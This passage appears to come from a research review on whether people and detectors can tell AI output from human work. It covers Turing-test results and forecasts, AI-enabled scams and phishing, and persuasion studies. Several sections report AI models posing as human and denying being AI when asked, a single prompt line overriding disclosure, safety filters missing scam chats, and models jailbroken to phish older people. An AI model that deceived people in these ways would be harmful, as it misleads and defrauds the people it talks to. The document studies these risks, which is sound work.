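Each row shows how detectors improved on the same texts, by about 40 points in total. Each column shows how the same detectors did on different models' writing, which is the more relevant comparison for forecasting AI writing. For the newer detectors, the 2026 models were three or four points harder to recognise than their predecessors. The oldest detectors were close to guessing throughout.

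Even the columns have flaws. The human texts came from a public dataset that newer detectors may have seen in training, and the oldest group contains only two models because companies had withdrawn many early ones. Anyone planning a long series needs detectors they can store and run themselves.

### Detectors for conversation and portraits

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, detectors read two conversations from Jones and Bergen's study and picked the one they judged to be between two people. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89.4% of the time, and the highest-scoring language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 77.9% of the time. The original human judges were right in 54.6% of the same games, even though they could choose their own questions and the software had only the transcripts.

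The language models had some of the same weaknesses as people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96% when the AI had no persona and 59% when it had one, while people scored 69% and 40%. GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording, did about equally well in both cases.

However, GPTZero scored only 59% against ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, while the two best language models identified it every time. GPTZero did poorly because ELIZA doesn't write like the systems it was built to recognise, not because ELIZA is more human-like than GPT-4.5. A low detector score can therefore mean that an AI system is unfamiliar to the detector, which is a serious problem for using detectors to measure realism.

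The benchmark's AI speakers are GPT-4.5 and older systems, and some of its detectors may have been trained on output from those systems. Its scores will measure how detectors improve, but not whether chatbots are becoming more human-like, unless somebody adds new conversations.

Portraits are an exception because people are still good at telling AI-generated ones from real photographs. Kim and colleagues' volunteers did so with 85% accuracy, and the researchers gave the same portraits to 19 AI models. The best models in June 2026 scored about 87%, roughly level with adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as AI, which reduced its overall accuracy to 88.6%.

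Changing the four practice portraits, combined with ordinary variation between runs, changed the models' answers at least once for about a quarter of the images. One model's accuracy ranged from 64% to 82% across such runs. Some models also strongly favoured one answer, while people of all ages showed almost no response bias. A series based on single runs of one model could therefore show a large change when neither the images nor the model had changed.

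### Fixed detectors on real posts

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) kept the detectors the same while the images changed, as a series of measurements over time requires. They collected 10,866 AI-generated images posted on X between 2023 and 2025, and an equal number of real photographs with misleading captions. They identified both kinds with the help of Community Notes, which users write to correct misleading posts. Six detectors then judged all the images without further training.

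Every detector caught a smaller share of the newer AI images. The table shows the hit rates for the four detectors the researchers report in detail.

| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 75% | 39% |
| BFree (specialised) | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general-purpose) | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general-purpose) | 61% | 46% |

False alarm rates stayed fairly steady, so the detectors hadn't simply become less likely to answer "AI". Assuming each half-year had equal numbers of real and AI images, RINE's d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.2 and Gemma's from 1.4 to 0.8.

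This decline is longer and more consistent than any in the human tests, but part of it may have the same cause as GPTZero's trouble with ELIZA. The specialised detectors were trained on images from older generators, so they could misclassify new images simply because those images are different, even if they look no more like photographs. Gemma had broader training and declined less, which fits that explanation.

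The images are dated by when they were posted, which can be long after the generator's release. An AI image could enter the collection only if somebody had written a note about the post, so images that fooled everyone are probably missing. Gemma 3 also helped to label the collection and could see the notes while doing so, which may have raised its own score. In a manual check, about nine in ten labels were right.

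A better series would keep the old detectors, add new ones every year and run all of them on every year's images. If the newest detectors also did worse on newer images, unfamiliarity would be a less convincing explanation, though still possible. Yuan and colleagues have already done this for text. Their 2026 detectors missed 13% of the texts by 2026 models, about twice the share they missed from older models.

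## How have forecasts built on "people cannot tell" turned out?

Alan Turing's forecast, the best known of this kind, came true more than 20 years late. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were probably about right on synthetic voices, though nobody seems to have run the exact test they had in mind. Forecasts about the hardest tests, which use two-hour conversations, are still unresolved.

### Turing's prediction and Turing's test

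In 1950 Turing predicted that in about 50 years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the person from the computer after five minutes of questions. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this prediction was separate from his criterion for passing the test, although many people treat it as the pass mark. His criterion had no time limit and required interrogators to go wrong as often with a machine as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers who announced in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed mistook the prediction for the criterion.

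In Jones and Bergen's tests, the prediction first came true with GPT-4, released in 2023. Judges in the two-party test were right 58% of the time, averaging their results for GPT-4 and real people. In the three-party game that Turing described, judges were right in 62% of games with LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024), below the 70% mark, even though the model had no persona prompt.

The mark is fairly easy to reach. By the same calculation, judges in the two-party test were right 72% of the time with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. A good chatbot from around 2000 might have met the mark closer to Turing's date, but Jones and Bergen didn't test any.

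Turing was much more cautious about a machine passing the test itself. Temtsin and colleagues quote him as saying in 1952 that it would take "at least 100 years". If GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% counts as a pass, a machine passed at least 27 years sooner than he forecast.

### A bet on 2029

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

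Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with the computer and with three people they don't know, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then labels all four as human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
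- get a median rank at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The rules exclude anyone whose intelligence is enhanced by a machine, so a judge couldn't consult an automated detector. Each side supplies one member of the committee that chooses the judges, and they agree on a third. The rules don't specify whether the judges must be experts or whether they are paid.

Three judges is a very small sample. Suppose an AI is so good that the judges are guessing, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The AI would pass one round of interviews about 56% of the time. A session has at least three rounds, and the rules don't say how many the computer has to pass. With three rounds, its chance would be 92% if one pass is enough and 18% if it has to pass them all. The number of passes the committee requires could affect the result more than a further improvement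 in the AI.

### Two hours with experts

The forecasting website Metaculus has a question with stricter conditions, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and human players must all have an expert understanding of current AI and its weaknesses, and must all try to make the AI fail.

But the pass mark is lenient. At least half the judges have to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human players. With one human player, this means a win rate of 50%, but with five, the AI has to beat only one of them with half the judges. By signal detection theory, it could then pass against judges with a d′ of about 1.15, who would pick it out in nearly 80% of three-party games. ELIZA did slightly better than that against Jones and Bergen's judges. The test's difficulty therefore comes almost entirely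 from the expertise and the two hours, and an organiser could make it much easier by recruiting more human players.

In October 2025 the median forecast for this test was May 2029. Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the Kurzweil–Kapor bet in response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. An earlier forecast, quoted in Manifold's *AGI When?*, was about 88%, with a median date of July 2028, though it isn't clear which of the two tests the date refers to. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute games evidently didn't persuade forecasters that the longer tests were close.

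Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were less confident. Two markets on the same bet stood at 52% and 55% in November 2025, according to Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Part of the gap may come from doubt that the right test will happen, since Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only the Long Now Foundation's own test. One trader also argued that no company would train an AI to lie well enough to pass. That argument looks weaker now, because a short persona prompt has been enough to make several models pose as people.

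Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a Loebner-style Turing test among other tasks, have moved much further. The Decoder reported a date of 2050 in early 2020, then October 2042, and about a year after that, January 2026. That month passed, and in October 2026 the Metaculus forecast was September 2027. For "general" AI, which has to pass a two-hour adversarial test among other tasks, it was November 2030.

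### Voice actors and Taylor Swift

AI researchers have made forecasts of this kind in a series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers in which a random subset forecast each of 32 milestones. Two of the milestones depended on listeners failing to notice a difference.

The first task was for an AI to read a passage aloud so that the result "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". The second was to produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as one that "experienced listeners" couldn't tell from a new Taylor Swift song. The survey asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

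The median answers in 2016 were 9 years for the voice and 10.8 years for the song, or about 2025 and 2027. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found no significant change in the forecast for the voice. Only eight people answered that question both times. Their combined forecast moved about three years, earlier or later depending on how the researchers averaged the answers.

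In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave the song at least a 50% chance by 2028. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) places the voice earlier than the song, so the date for the voice was also 2028 at the latest. It also shows that the expected wait for each was about two years shorter than in the 2022 survey, which puts the 2022 dates roughly a year later than the 2023 ones. Neither change was statistically significant. The song forecast therefore hardly moved between 2016 and 2023, although AI music changed a great deal.

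Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts and judged that neither milestone had been met by February 2023. This doesn't count against the researchers, because their median dates for both were still to come. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the full set of 32 milestones to be met by then, and judged that ten had been.

The forecast date for voice has now passed, and the evidence is mixed. Microsoft's 2021 system nearly matched the original speaker, but only in naturalness ratings. In October 2024, ordinary listeners in Lavan and colleagues' experiments were right about cloned voices only 52% of the time. That result nearly meets the milestone on time, but the clips were single sentences, the speakers weren't voice actors and the listeners weren't experts. An expert hearing several minutes of an audiobook might still notice that the voice was artificial.

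There is less evidence for the song. The Deezer survey and the tests with Suno asked whether a song was AI-made, not whether it could pass as a particular singer's. A generator could succeed at one and fail at the other, since fans know Taylor Swift's voice and lyrics far better than an unknown band's. Labs may also have legal reasons not to imitate her, but researchers in the forecasting survey were told to ignore whether a lab would choose to do it, so a milestone like this can be feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded the same survey, warns that dating an achievement is hard and subjective even when there is something to examine.

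### What counts as passing?

Jones and Bergen say that GPT-4.5 passed a standard three-party Turing test. Their evidence is strong, because judges in a randomised, preregistered study picked the AI as the human more often than they picked the real person.

Critics reply that five minutes of small talk with non-experts is too easy a test. On Manifold, one trader took the result as strong evidence that a model would soon pass the full test. Another said a high-quality test needs AI experts as judges, science PhDs as the human players, and hours for each interview.

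Turing's remarks partly support each side. His criterion had no time limit, which favours the critics. But Temtsin and colleagues note that in 1952 he said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, and his 1950 prediction was about an average interrogator. Requiring AI experts may improve the test, but it would change what he proposed.

The objection about time has also weakened. Temtsin and colleagues recommend 14 to 23 minutes for a test that compares the machine with a 50% benchmark. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games fall within that range, and both language models still won more than half of theirs. No one has yet run a two-hour test with experts.

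The strict version may also measure the wrong thing. An expert might still recognise an AI by a harmless quirk, or because it knows too much, long after it can do most people's jobs. A forecaster interested in the economy or in dangerous capabilities could then wait years for a result that gives little information about either.

The table shows how much the date depends on the conditions. The forecasts are from October 2025.

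| Conversation and judges | What the AI has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, ordinary judges | Hold judges to 70% correct | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 5 minutes, ordinary judges | Win half its games | LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) |
| 5 minutes, students only | Win half its games | GPT-4.5 (2025) |
| 15 minutes, ordinary judges | Win half its games | LLaMa-3.1-405B (2024) |
| 2 hours, judges chosen by a committee | Pass the Kurzweil–Kapor rules | 85% chance by the end of 2029 |
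| 2 hours, expert judges and players | Pass the Metaculus rules | Median forecast May 2029 |

Tripling the length of the conversation didn't change the date, but using a different group of judges moved it from 2024 to 2025. Adding both experts and two hours moves it to about 2029, but nobody knows how much of that delay each one causes.

The effect of payment is also unknown, because Jones and Bergen's judges earned nothing extra for being right. In the all-human games run by Wellyanto and colleagues, the judge and the real person each got $5 for a correct guess, and the impersonator got $10 for a wrong one. Judges were right only 57% of the time, but the study had no unpaid games for comparison. If payment made judges right in 10 more games in every 100, GPT-5's win rate in the 15-minute games would fall from 59% to 49%, which is still about even. If it made them right in 20 more, the win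 rate would fall to 39%, and it would take a better model to fulfill the forecast.

### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

Most of these disputes come from details that the original question left out. A good question would settle the following in advance:

- **Who will run the test, and what happens if nobody does.** Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* depended on a contest that last took place in 2019, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous".
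- **Whether the AI has to pass or only be capable of passing.** "Feasible" invites an argument about what a lab could do in private.
- **Who the judges and human players are**, including their expertise, their pay and any software they can use.
- **How much the judges have to ask.** A time limit alone isn't enough, since judges in the Finnish test asked few questions in long games.
- **Which model and prompt count, and how many attempts are allowed.** With enough attempts, even a mediocre system will eventually pass a test with three judges.
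- **The pass mark and the sample size.** If the AI's win rate has to be significantly above 40%, a model with a true rate of 50% needs about 150 independent games for an 80% chance of passing.

The voice milestone could be rewritten as a test in which sound engineers hear pairs of recordings of the same passage, one read by a professional voice actor and one by a named model. Each recording would last at least a minute, and the engineers would earn a bonus for each correct answer. The question would resolve "yes" if they mistook the AI for the human in significantly more than 40% of pairs, "no" if a test was completed by the deadline but fell short, and "not applicable" if nobody had run one by then.

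## What do the results say about the risk of deception?

People miss a lot of AI content even when they are looking for it, but test results alone can't show how many would go on to lose money or believe a lie, because failing to recognise AI is only one part of a successful deception. The evidence from real scams is also thin, and most of it can't separate the effect of AI's realism from that of its low cost.

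### Five steps

For a deception that uses AI to succeed, five things usually have to happen:

1. The message, call or picture reaches the target.
2. The target doesn't suspect that AI might be involved.
3. The target fails to recognise the AI content.
4. The target doesn't check in another way, such as by calling the supposed sender back.
5. The target acts, for example by paying or by sharing a post.

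Discrimination tests measure the third step, usually among people who know to look for AI. Loth and colleagues similarly divided disinformation campaigns into stages, borrowing the idea from computer security, where defenders can stop an attack by interrupting any one stage.

Suppose a scammer calls 10,000 people with a cloned voice. If 60% believe the voice is real, a tenth of those don't check the story, and half of those who don't check pay, the scammer gets 300 payments. A perfect clone that everyone believed would raise the total to 500, while calling ten times as many people with the original clone would raise it to 3,000. If half of the 600 people who didn't check had called back and discovered the scam, the original total would have fallen to 150.

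These numbers are invented, and in practice the steps affect one another, since a more convincing voice may also make people less likely to check. But once people miss most fakes, better fakes can add only a limited number of victims.

### Real targets get no warning

Jones and Bergen (2024) argue in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that their results probably set a lower limit on the rate of deception in everyday life. Their judges knew they might be talking to an AI and their only task was to find out, whereas most people answering a message are thinking about something else.

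*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments, cites an experiment that supports this. Participants identified 10.7% of AI-generated videos when there was no warning label and 21.6% when there was one.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend people online and then push fake investments. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. The volunteers had no warning that either might be an AI and believed both were human, but one was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and GPT-4o (2024). The agent sent its replies in short bursts, added small typing errors and went offline at night. Some volunteers briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much.

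On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons. The human partners also had only six hours of training, so professional scammers might have done better.

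Passing as human may have been necessary for the AI to succeed, but it can't explain why the AI did better than a real person. The AI may have done better because it listened well. In their comments, the volunteers described it as a good listener, and they sent it 70–80% of their messages.

### What a real target can do that a judge can't

In other ways, tests may make people look more vulnerable than they are. A judge usually gets an item without its context. Someone who gets a call from a "brother" in trouble may notice that the number is unfamiliar, or remember that he never asks for money. They can also hang up and call him on the number they already have, which works however good the fake voice is.

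People can also reject a message without working out who made it. In the news study by Loth and colleagues, participants were right about 68% of the fake stories when judging whether they were true, but about only 58% of the AI-written ones when judging who had written them. They may tire, though. Their accuracy at spotting false stories was 71% over the first ten items and 61% over items 21 to 30. (The researchers treat this trend as exploratory, partly because it doesn't account for people who dropped out.)

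Some targets have no good way to check what they are sent. A company that handles refunds often has only a customer's photograph and a short description, and customers have reportedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested people on this kind of evidence, using 200 real photographs of things like faulty products and dented cars, and versions of each made by six image generators. Overall, 136 members of the public were right 64.8% of the time, but they caught only 48.5% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51% of those from Flux 2 Max. When the photograph is nearly all the evidence, such scores are a much better guide to the risk than they are for a call from a relative.

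Recognising AI doesn't always prevent harm either. Bengio and colleagues point out that fake sexual images can humiliate the person they depict even when everyone knows they are fake. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of telephone scams in which people often went along with the caller despite saying they were suspicious.

### Why most accusations would be wrong

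Suppose 1% of the items someone sees online are AI-made, and this person has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are AI-made and 9,900 are human. The person flags 60 of the AI items and 3,960 of the human ones. Only 60 of the 4,020 flagged items, or about 1.5%, are AI-made.

The same person would score 60% in a test where half the items were AI-made, and 60% of the items they flagged would be AI-made. The difference comes entirely from how rare AI items are.

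Josephs and colleagues found that people become more reluctant to answer "AI" when fakes are rare. The table compares the judge above with a more cautious judge and with the text detector Pangram (97% hits, 0.01% false alarms). The cautious judge has the hit and false-alarm rates of the group that saw few fakes in the Josephs experiment.

| Share of items that are AI | Correct flags: 60% hits, 40% false alarms | Correct flags: 55% hits, 14% false alarms | Correct flags: Pangram's rates |
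|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 99% |
| 10% | 14% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | Almost 100% |

When 1% of the content is AI-generated, even the cautious judge is wrong about 96% of the items they flag. Someone with a 60% hit rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.6% for half of their flags to be right, which is far lower than ordinary people achieve in these tests.

The true share of AI content varies a lot from place to place. Bengio and colleagues cite Meta's figure that AI made about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on its platforms around the 2024 elections. Among misleading posts on X, Chrysidis and colleagues classified 16% of those with images and 13% of those with videos as AI-generated. If 16% of items were AI-generated, about 22% of the items that the first judge in the table flagged as AI would actually be AI-generated.

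Mistaking human work for AI output can hurt the person who made it. Dibia found suspicion of AI authorship in every category of book he examined, including gardening, where nearly 6% of critical reviews raised it. Authors who did write their own books have no easy way to prove it.

Listeners can be as suspicious of real voices as of synthetic ones. Bhatti and colleagues had 22 people listen to 16 recordings of scam calls, half read by people and half by synthetic voices from Play.ht. Most listeners called the recording AI for five of the eight human recordings, and human for six of the eight synthetic ones. Average accuracy was 37.5%. The paper also reports a d′ of about zero, which would mean about 50% accuracy, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The test used only two human speakers, who read scripts with the "ums" already written in, and this may have made them sound artificial.

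All of those recordings were scams, so a listener who correctly decided that a caller was human would have been in just as much danger. "Is this AI?" can therefore be the wrong question to ask about a suspicious call.

### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught in misconduct on a genuine recording can plausibly claim that AI made it, without using any AI themselves. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls this the liar's dividend.

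False alarm rates are the most relevant test results here. In the video tests, judges called between 23% and 42% of real clips AI. Those rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday scrolling, because the judges expected fakes. But a politician who dismisses a real video as AI also leads viewers to expect a fake, much as the tests did. The tests may therefore be a better guide to the liar's dividend than to fraud, where nobody warns the target.

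The test results still can't show how often such a denial would work. Viewers would also consider whether they trust the politician, whether other witnesses were present and where the recording came from. Headlines claiming that people can't tell real from fake probably help the liar too, especially when people did better than chance in the study behind them.

### Phishing experiments

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Experiments can measure how often people do so, which is closer to real harm than their judgement about who wrote the email.

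*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 9,000 people at a large university. Emails written by a language model, which appeared to come from inside the university, were as effective as emails written by communications professionals. The danger is that criminals can now get professional-quality emails without paying a professional. The result doesn't suggest that AI emails are unusually persuasive.

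In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a language model used people's public social media posts to write personalised emails. Participants gave these an average realism rating of 4.17, while another group gave real phishing emails 3.77. Across 35 AI-written emails, people were less suspicious when the email was more personal (a correlation of −0.49) and when the sender seemed more credible (−0.44). AI probably helped by making it easier to tailor an email to one person, though a patient human scammer could also write such an email. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show how many people would have clicked.

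In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study about email, and recorded clicks from some of them. A click shows that every defence failed, but it can't show whether the person would also have clicked on a human-written email.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played company employees and took phone calls from an AI that tried to get confidential information out of them. Each new group received more warnings about giving sensitive data to unfamiliar callers. The researchers could observe separately whether people realised the caller wasn't human and whether they gave the information away.

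### Fraud outside the laboratory

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that in January 2024, criminals used a video conference with AI-generated participants to get the engineering company Arup to authorise $25 million in transfers. The fake participants had to be convincing on a call, so realism clearly mattered, but we can't tell from one case whether a cruder fake would also have worked.

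In the same month, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received an automated call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs, which offers voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. A human impressionist might have sounded as good as the clone. The consultant was later fined $6 million.

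Nobody has reliable totals for this kind of crime. Bengio and colleagues write that most of the evidence comes from databases of individual incidents, and that victims often don't report fraud because they are embarrassed. Reported incidents have risen since 2021, but some of the increase could come from greater press attention.

Scam ads can reach very large audiences. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission*. The ads had received billions of impressions in the EU. Some showed AI-generated public figures claiming to have made money from bogus investments, but the total covers all the fraudulent ads, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of AI. In the United States, *Grandma got her gun* (2026), by ISD, a group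 that tracks extremism, found that scam ads for fake gun permits had reached millions of people on Meta's platforms. These ads often used AI-generated content to target older people and veterans.

Cheap content doesn't necessarily reach many people, however. Distributing content often costs more than making it, according to Bengio and colleagues, and AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little evidence that people had shared the content widely. People can also deceive others without realistic fakes. In the posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the misleading videos were genuine but had false descriptions.

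Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and gaining their trust, mostly through scripted text chats. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they had used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies, which lets one operation target people in many more languages.

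Cost was the main obstacle to replacing the workers altogether, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a language model to run the whole conversation. Full automation won't make sense for these gangs until the price of AI falls further or the compounds become harder to run.

To isolate the effect of realism, researchers would have to run the same scam on similar people at the same scale and change only the quality of the fake. None of the fraud cases or totals comes from such a comparison. They show that criminals use AI and that some victims lose a lot of money, but not how many of those victims would have avoided the loss if the fake had been less realistic.

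### The figures in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues cite discrimination tests to support their claim that AI content has become "harder to distinguish from real media" since January 2025. They report that participants in one study mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time, and that listeners in another mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time.

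*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 study, reports that undergraduate judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time after five-minute conversations in which it had a persona prompt. They called real people human 71% of the time. Together those rates give an accuracy of 47% and a d′ of about −0.2. The students couldn't tell GPT-4o from a person, but the 77% alone makes the result look much more extreme than it was, because they answered "human" about three-quarters of the time whoever they were talking to.

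The 80% figure is a more serious problem. It comes from the same-speaker experiment by Barrington and colleagues, in which listeners weren't asked about AI. In their real-or-AI test, listeners took only 39% of the clones for real. The main text of the Safety Report describes the 80% more accurately, as the share of cases in which people took a clone to be the real speaker. Someone who read only the summary would think people missed twice as many fake voices as they did in this study.

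The main text also cites Barrington and colleagues and the review by Diel and colleagues for the statement that people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes. The review is a fair source for that, but listeners in Barrington and colleagues' voice study did significantly better than chance on both real and cloned voices.

Neither figure can show a change since January 2025, because the voice study tested one cloning service at one time and GPT-4o came out in 2024. The Safety Report says there is limited evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory.

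### Marks, signatures and disclosure

Some defences work even if nobody can see or hear the difference between AI output and human work. One is a watermark, a signal that an AI system hides in its output so that software can identify it. But skilled users can remove watermarks, particularly if they run an openly available model on their own computers, so the absence of a watermark is weak evidence that an item is real.

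Another option is to mark genuine recordings. A camera can attach a digital signature that records where and when a file originated, and software can check it later. This is more useful against the liar's dividend, because it gives an honest photographer something to show when a politician claims that a picture is fake. But a missing signature will mean little until most cameras add one, and a signature can't show whether a genuine image has a false caption.

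AI companies could also keep logs of everything their systems produce and check suspicious items against them. Bengio and colleagues note that this is hard to do on a large scale and raises privacy concerns, because the logs would record what users had asked for.

For legal disputes, Tan and colleagues recommend combining signatures with trained human reviewers and AI models. The four models they tested never labeled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image. A court therefore has good reason to investigate a photograph that one of these models flags, but a photograph that isn't flagged could easily still be fake.

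The people most likely to deceive have no reason to follow disclosure rules. Dibia mentions that Amazon asks authors to disclose their use of AI, and cites a study of self-published fiction in which none of the books with substantial AI-written text carried a disclosure.

Chatbots don't reliably disclose that they are AI either. Gressel and colleagues tested models from the major AI companies and found that all of them would pose as human and deny being AI when asked directly. In the WhatsApp experiment, a single sentence in the prompt overrode the models' training to disclose. Three common safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations, because the messages looked like ordinary friendly chat. A legal duty to disclose would help people who deal with legitimate companies, but a scammer could turn the disclosure off.

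## Does failing to recognise AI make people easier to persuade?

Failing to recognise AI usually doesn't make people much easier to persuade. In most experiments, AI has changed people's minds about as much when they knew it was AI as when they thought a person was involved. The main exception is *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), in which people who thought they were chatting with a human about Covid conspiracy theories changed their minds nearly twice as much as people who knew it was AI.

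AI might persuade people because they mistake it for a person and trust it as they would a person, or its arguments might work whoever people think wrote them. Only in the first case would AI become more persuasive as people got worse at recognising it. To test this, researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they thought they were dealing with a person or an AI, or they can tell a randomly chosen group that the AI is a person. Random assignment gives stronger evidence, because people's guesses may depend on how convincing they found the argument.

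### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States debated in writing for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4 (2023). Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation.

Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, but they also mistook 48% of human opponents for AI, so their d′ was only about 0.7. However, the researchers had told them to focus on persuading their opponent, not on working out whether it was human.

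When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent (95% interval 26% to 161%). If GPT-4 and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the personal facts, the odds were 22% higher, but the interval ran from −16% to 77%. The human opponents were ordinary participants arguing an assigned side under a time limit, so GPT-4 wasn't compared with skilled persuaders.

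The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. An *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The difference was 49%, with an interval from −3% to 128%. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also describes mixed results for personalised messages.

Participants who thought they were debating an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent (interval 3% to 83%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if GPT-4 had persuaded people by passing as human. These participants may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or decided that such good arguments must come from one. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for what participants believed about their opponent, GPT-4's advantage fell only from 81% to 70%.

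### Changing only the label

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages in June 2024, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Participants were equally likely to be told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author.

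Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.0 point more with the human label than with the AI label, but the interval ran from −0.8 to 2.9, so the difference could be due to chance. The results with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.1 points.

These results rule out a large effect of the label, but not a modest one. When Gallegos and colleagues removed participants who hadn't believed the label, the human label's advantage grew to 1.8 points (−0.1 to 3.7), up to about a third of the message's whole effect. Older participants responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. Both labels also claimed expertise, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have worked differently.

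Conversations allow a harder test, because believing that the other party is human could matter more when they reply. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. Half the participants were told they were talking to an AI, and the rest were told it was an "expert".

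Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. In their comments, 45% of the people who saw the "expert" label clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

AI can also spread false beliefs without posing as a person. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading text about economics influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies.

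### The Covid experiment

Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to make people readier to change their minds, because they would feel less judged by a machine. They recruited people in the US and Britain with negative views of the Covid vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) argue with each of them against a conspiracy theory they believed.

Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

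Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (interval 2.6 to 9.2). Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, which may explain part of the gap.

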